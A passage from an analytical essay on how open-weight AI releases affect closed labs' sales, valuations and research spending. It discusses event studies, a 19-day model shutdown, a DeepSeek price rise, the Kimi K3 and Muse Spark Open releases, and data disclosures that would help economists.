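| Tasks it cannot do | $5.0 million | $6.5 million | 30% |

If the first group had also grown by 30%, it would have reached $13.0 million. So although closed labs' sales went up, the release appears to have cost them $2.5 million a week, or 19% of what they would have earned on those tasks (β is about −0.21).

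The calculation assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the release. An analyst can partly check this by pretending the release happened two months earlier. If the assumption holds, the method should find no effect.

A harder problem is that the release can affect the comparison group too. Suppose customers saved money on the easier tasks and spent $0.5 million a week of it on closed models for the harder ones. Without the release, spending on the harder tasks would have grown by only 20%, so the comparison overstates the loss. The true loss on the easier tasks is $1.5 million a week, and the labs got a third of that back. If a lab responds to the release by cutting all its prices, spending falls in both groups and the comparison understates the loss.

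### Look for a jump around the release date

An event study measures how far a price, a valuation or a spending plan moves around a release, compared with how it would normally have moved. For a share, the simplest version subtracts the market's return from the share's return over the same days. The analyst has to choose the day the news arrived, which may be well before anyone can download the weights, and how long a window to measure around it. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, but by Taboga's account share prices mostly reacted between January 24 and 27. A longer window captures slow reactions like this one, but also more unrelated news.

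In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) applied the method to 23 open and 24 closed releases, tracking US bond yields from 15 business days before each release to 15 after. Because many of these windows overlapped, he estimated the releases' effects together. Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. He then reshuffled the release dates between the two groups 5,000 times, and the results mostly suggested that the difference was not due to chance.

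Investors therefore seem to treat the two kinds of release as different economic news, but it is much less clear what difference they see. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead more companies to borrow and invest, or that investors expect them to bring faster growth or greater danger. Bond yields don't isolate what investors expect labs to earn. Share prices reflect those expectations more directly, but his results for technology companies were too noisy to support a conclusion.

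A lab's valuation can fall without affecting its research, so an analyst should also check whether the lab or its parent company cuts planned spending in the months after the release, relative to companies less exposed to open models.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreigners from using it and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Some trusted American organizations got Mythos back early, and Fable returned on July 1.

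When a closed model disappears, researchers get a rare chance to see where its customers go. If few turn to open models, open models probably weren't taking many of its sales while it was available.

One careful study of the shutdown, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), followed 297 developers who had used Fable through Claude Code and compared them with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8. Claude Code can record which model helped write a proposed change to a project's code. While Fable was available, 82% of the Fable group's proposed changes listed Fable. During the shutdown, 75% listed Opus 4.8. After Fable came back, only 27% listed Fable.

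Hua measured the share of proposed changes that developers accepted into a project within seven days. Access to Fable raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero, even though Fable scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on a well-known coding benchmark. Hua also found no gain across five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next.

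This bears on s, the value of research. If losing the newest model for 19 days barely affects finished work, a short delay at the frontier may do society little harm, as in the earlier example where a rival's model was nearly as good. But there was little room for improvement, since more than 90% of changes went through within a week even before Fable came out. Authors also approved most of their own changes, so the measure is a weak indicator of quality, and it can't capture time saved. Hua tested the method by comparing two periods without Fable and found a difference of 2.6 points. That could be chance, but it is larger than the measured effect of Fable, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

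The study's records also cover only Claude Code, so they would largely miss developers who switched to open models, which is the switching that matters most here. OpenRouter or Vercel could measure it by following customers who bought Fable in its first three days and comparing their later spending on open models with that of Opus customers.

Such a study would still have to account for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 13, the day after the shutdown. Opus customers could also try it, which helps, but the result would describe what happens when a closed model is shut down just as a strong open one is released. The R Street Institute argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers, but gives no usage figures.

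### DeepSeek's price rise of August 16

DeepSeek announced its new prices on August 13 and began charging them three days later. The price of a million output tokens from V4 Pro, the larger of its two V4 models, rose from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. The peak-hour price of cached input, which makes up most of what agents send, rose twelvefold, based on figures in Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026).

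A price rise this large could show whether open-model users switch to closed labs when an open model gets expensive. They might instead switch to another open model or buy the same one from a different host, and the closed labs would then gain nothing. A study would need records from several sellers to distinguish these cases.

Comparing usage in the first and second halves of August would give a misleading picture of how sensitive customers are to price. DeepSeek launched the official version of V4 Pro along with the new prices, so customers were paying more for a different product. It had also warned them of the increase several days earlier. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* connects the increase with a shortage of computing power. If heavy demand caused the price rise, usage might stay high afterward and make customers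 look less sensitive to price than they are.

The peak-hour rule offers a better test, because it changes the price several times a day while the model stays the same. The price halves at 6 p.m. in Beijing, which is noon in Berlin in summer. An analyst could compare European customers' use just before and just after noon, then subtract the difference between those periods in the weeks before August 16, when the price was the same all day. Some customers will delay jobs until the cheaper hours, which would exaggerate the response, so the analyst should also check whether their daily totals changed.

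No one seems to have published a study of the price rise yet, but DeepSeek and the routing platforms already have the hourly records needed for one.

### Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, but promised to release the weights by July 27, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Between those dates, K3 was in effect a closed model from a strong new competitor. Comparing what happened after each date could therefore separate the effect of one more good model from the effect of letting other companies host it.

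The comparison works for use and for hosts' prices, but badly for share prices, because investors knew from the start that the weights were coming. Scientific American reported that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions within days, so measured demand in the first period is also too low. Within two weeks of the launch, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, OpenAI had cut the price of Luna by 80%, and Washington was debating a ban.

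Taboga compared the market's reaction to K3 with its reaction to DeepSeek R1:

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Z.ai | No figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No figure | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No figure | −1.8% |

R1 was cheap to train and run, and investors worried that AI would need fewer chips. K3 cost nearly as much to use as closed models, and other Chinese developers of open models suffered the heaviest losses. Taboga argues that these companies had little to sell besides their models, whereas large American firms also have established products, customers and computing capacity.

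Anthropic lost less than the Nasdaq, so the table shows no sign that investors expected K3 to hurt it in particular. This is weak evidence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time, so their figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin. Companies were also reporting earnings that week, investors were already marking down chip makers, and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga does not attribute any of the changes to the releases.

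Meta's Muse Spark Open could show more clearly what publishing weights does. Fortune (2026) reported on August 10 that Meta planned to publish the weights of its closed Muse Spark 1.2 model, and the open version followed on October 15. Customers could compare much the same model before and after anyone could host it, though *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) mentions extra safety training for the open version. Seven outside platforms offered the open version on the first day, so limited capacity was less likely to hide demand.

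Muse Spark Open is also American. For companies that refuse to use Chinese models, it was a large improvement on the open models they could already use. Companies that were happy with Kimi gained much less. If spending on closed models fell more at the companies that refuse Chinese models, the release probably caused the difference.

An event study of share prices would be nearly useless, because investors had known about the plan for two months. Patience also describes other news that week that could have moved prices. Meta had released its stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, three days earlier, bad inflation data had hit the data-center company CoreWeave, and AI stocks fell on news that OpenAI's revenue was lower than people had thought. By early December there were only seven weeks of usage data, which is probably too little for a careful study.

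### The long-run effect on research

These events can't show how much frontier research open models will prevent over several years, because no lab changes its research program over a 19-day shutdown or one rival's price change. Any effect will come from investors and managers slowly revising how much they expect future models to earn.

There is also no comparison group, because every frontier lab faces the same open models at the same time. A difference-in-differences study would absorb any shared fall in research into the time effects, γₜ, and show no effect from open models. An analyst could compare labs that depend on selling models with those that have other sources of profit, such as Google. But with only a handful of labs, one executive's change of strategy could dominate the result.

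Researchers who measure the benefits of openness have the same difficulty. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) examined how active language-model researchers were on the code-sharing site GitHub after Meta released its first Llama model in 2023. It found signs of growing activity, but warned against strong claims about the cause. One version of the analysis covered only the 17 days after the release, to exclude the effects of OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out soon afterward. Such a short period misses nearly all the research that a new model might inspire.

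### The cheapest useful disclosures

The most useful addition for the effort would be one extra line in company filings that splits the computing bill between serving customers and research. Labs already have to decide how to divide their machines, so the figure should take little work to produce. Economists could use it to determine the gross margin, and a few years of such figures would let them observe directly, for the first time, how research spending moves with profit. A total published once a year reveals little about what the research is for, though labs may still object that rivals would learn from it.

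Routing platforms could publish a monthly table of how much spending moved from each closed developer to open models, and how much moved back. They already have the records and would not need to name any customer. The payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter, one such platform, according to Mozilla. If Stripe also handles some OpenRouter customers' payments to labs, it might be able to include purchases made outside OpenRouter.

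Cloud providers could add data on the larger, more cautious companies that rarely use routing platforms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell both open and closed models, so they could report spending on each by industry and customer size. They have more reason to refuse, because the figures would reveal how well their own and their partners' models sell. They also can't easily count open models that customers install on rented machines.

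That leaves local use to official surveys, which are slower and more expensive than the other sources. A statistics office could limit the cost by adding two questions to a business survey it already runs, asking whether the company runs an AI model on machines it controls and what it would use if it could not. The answers would be rough, but B is now a guess, so even an estimate that was wrong by half would be an improvement.
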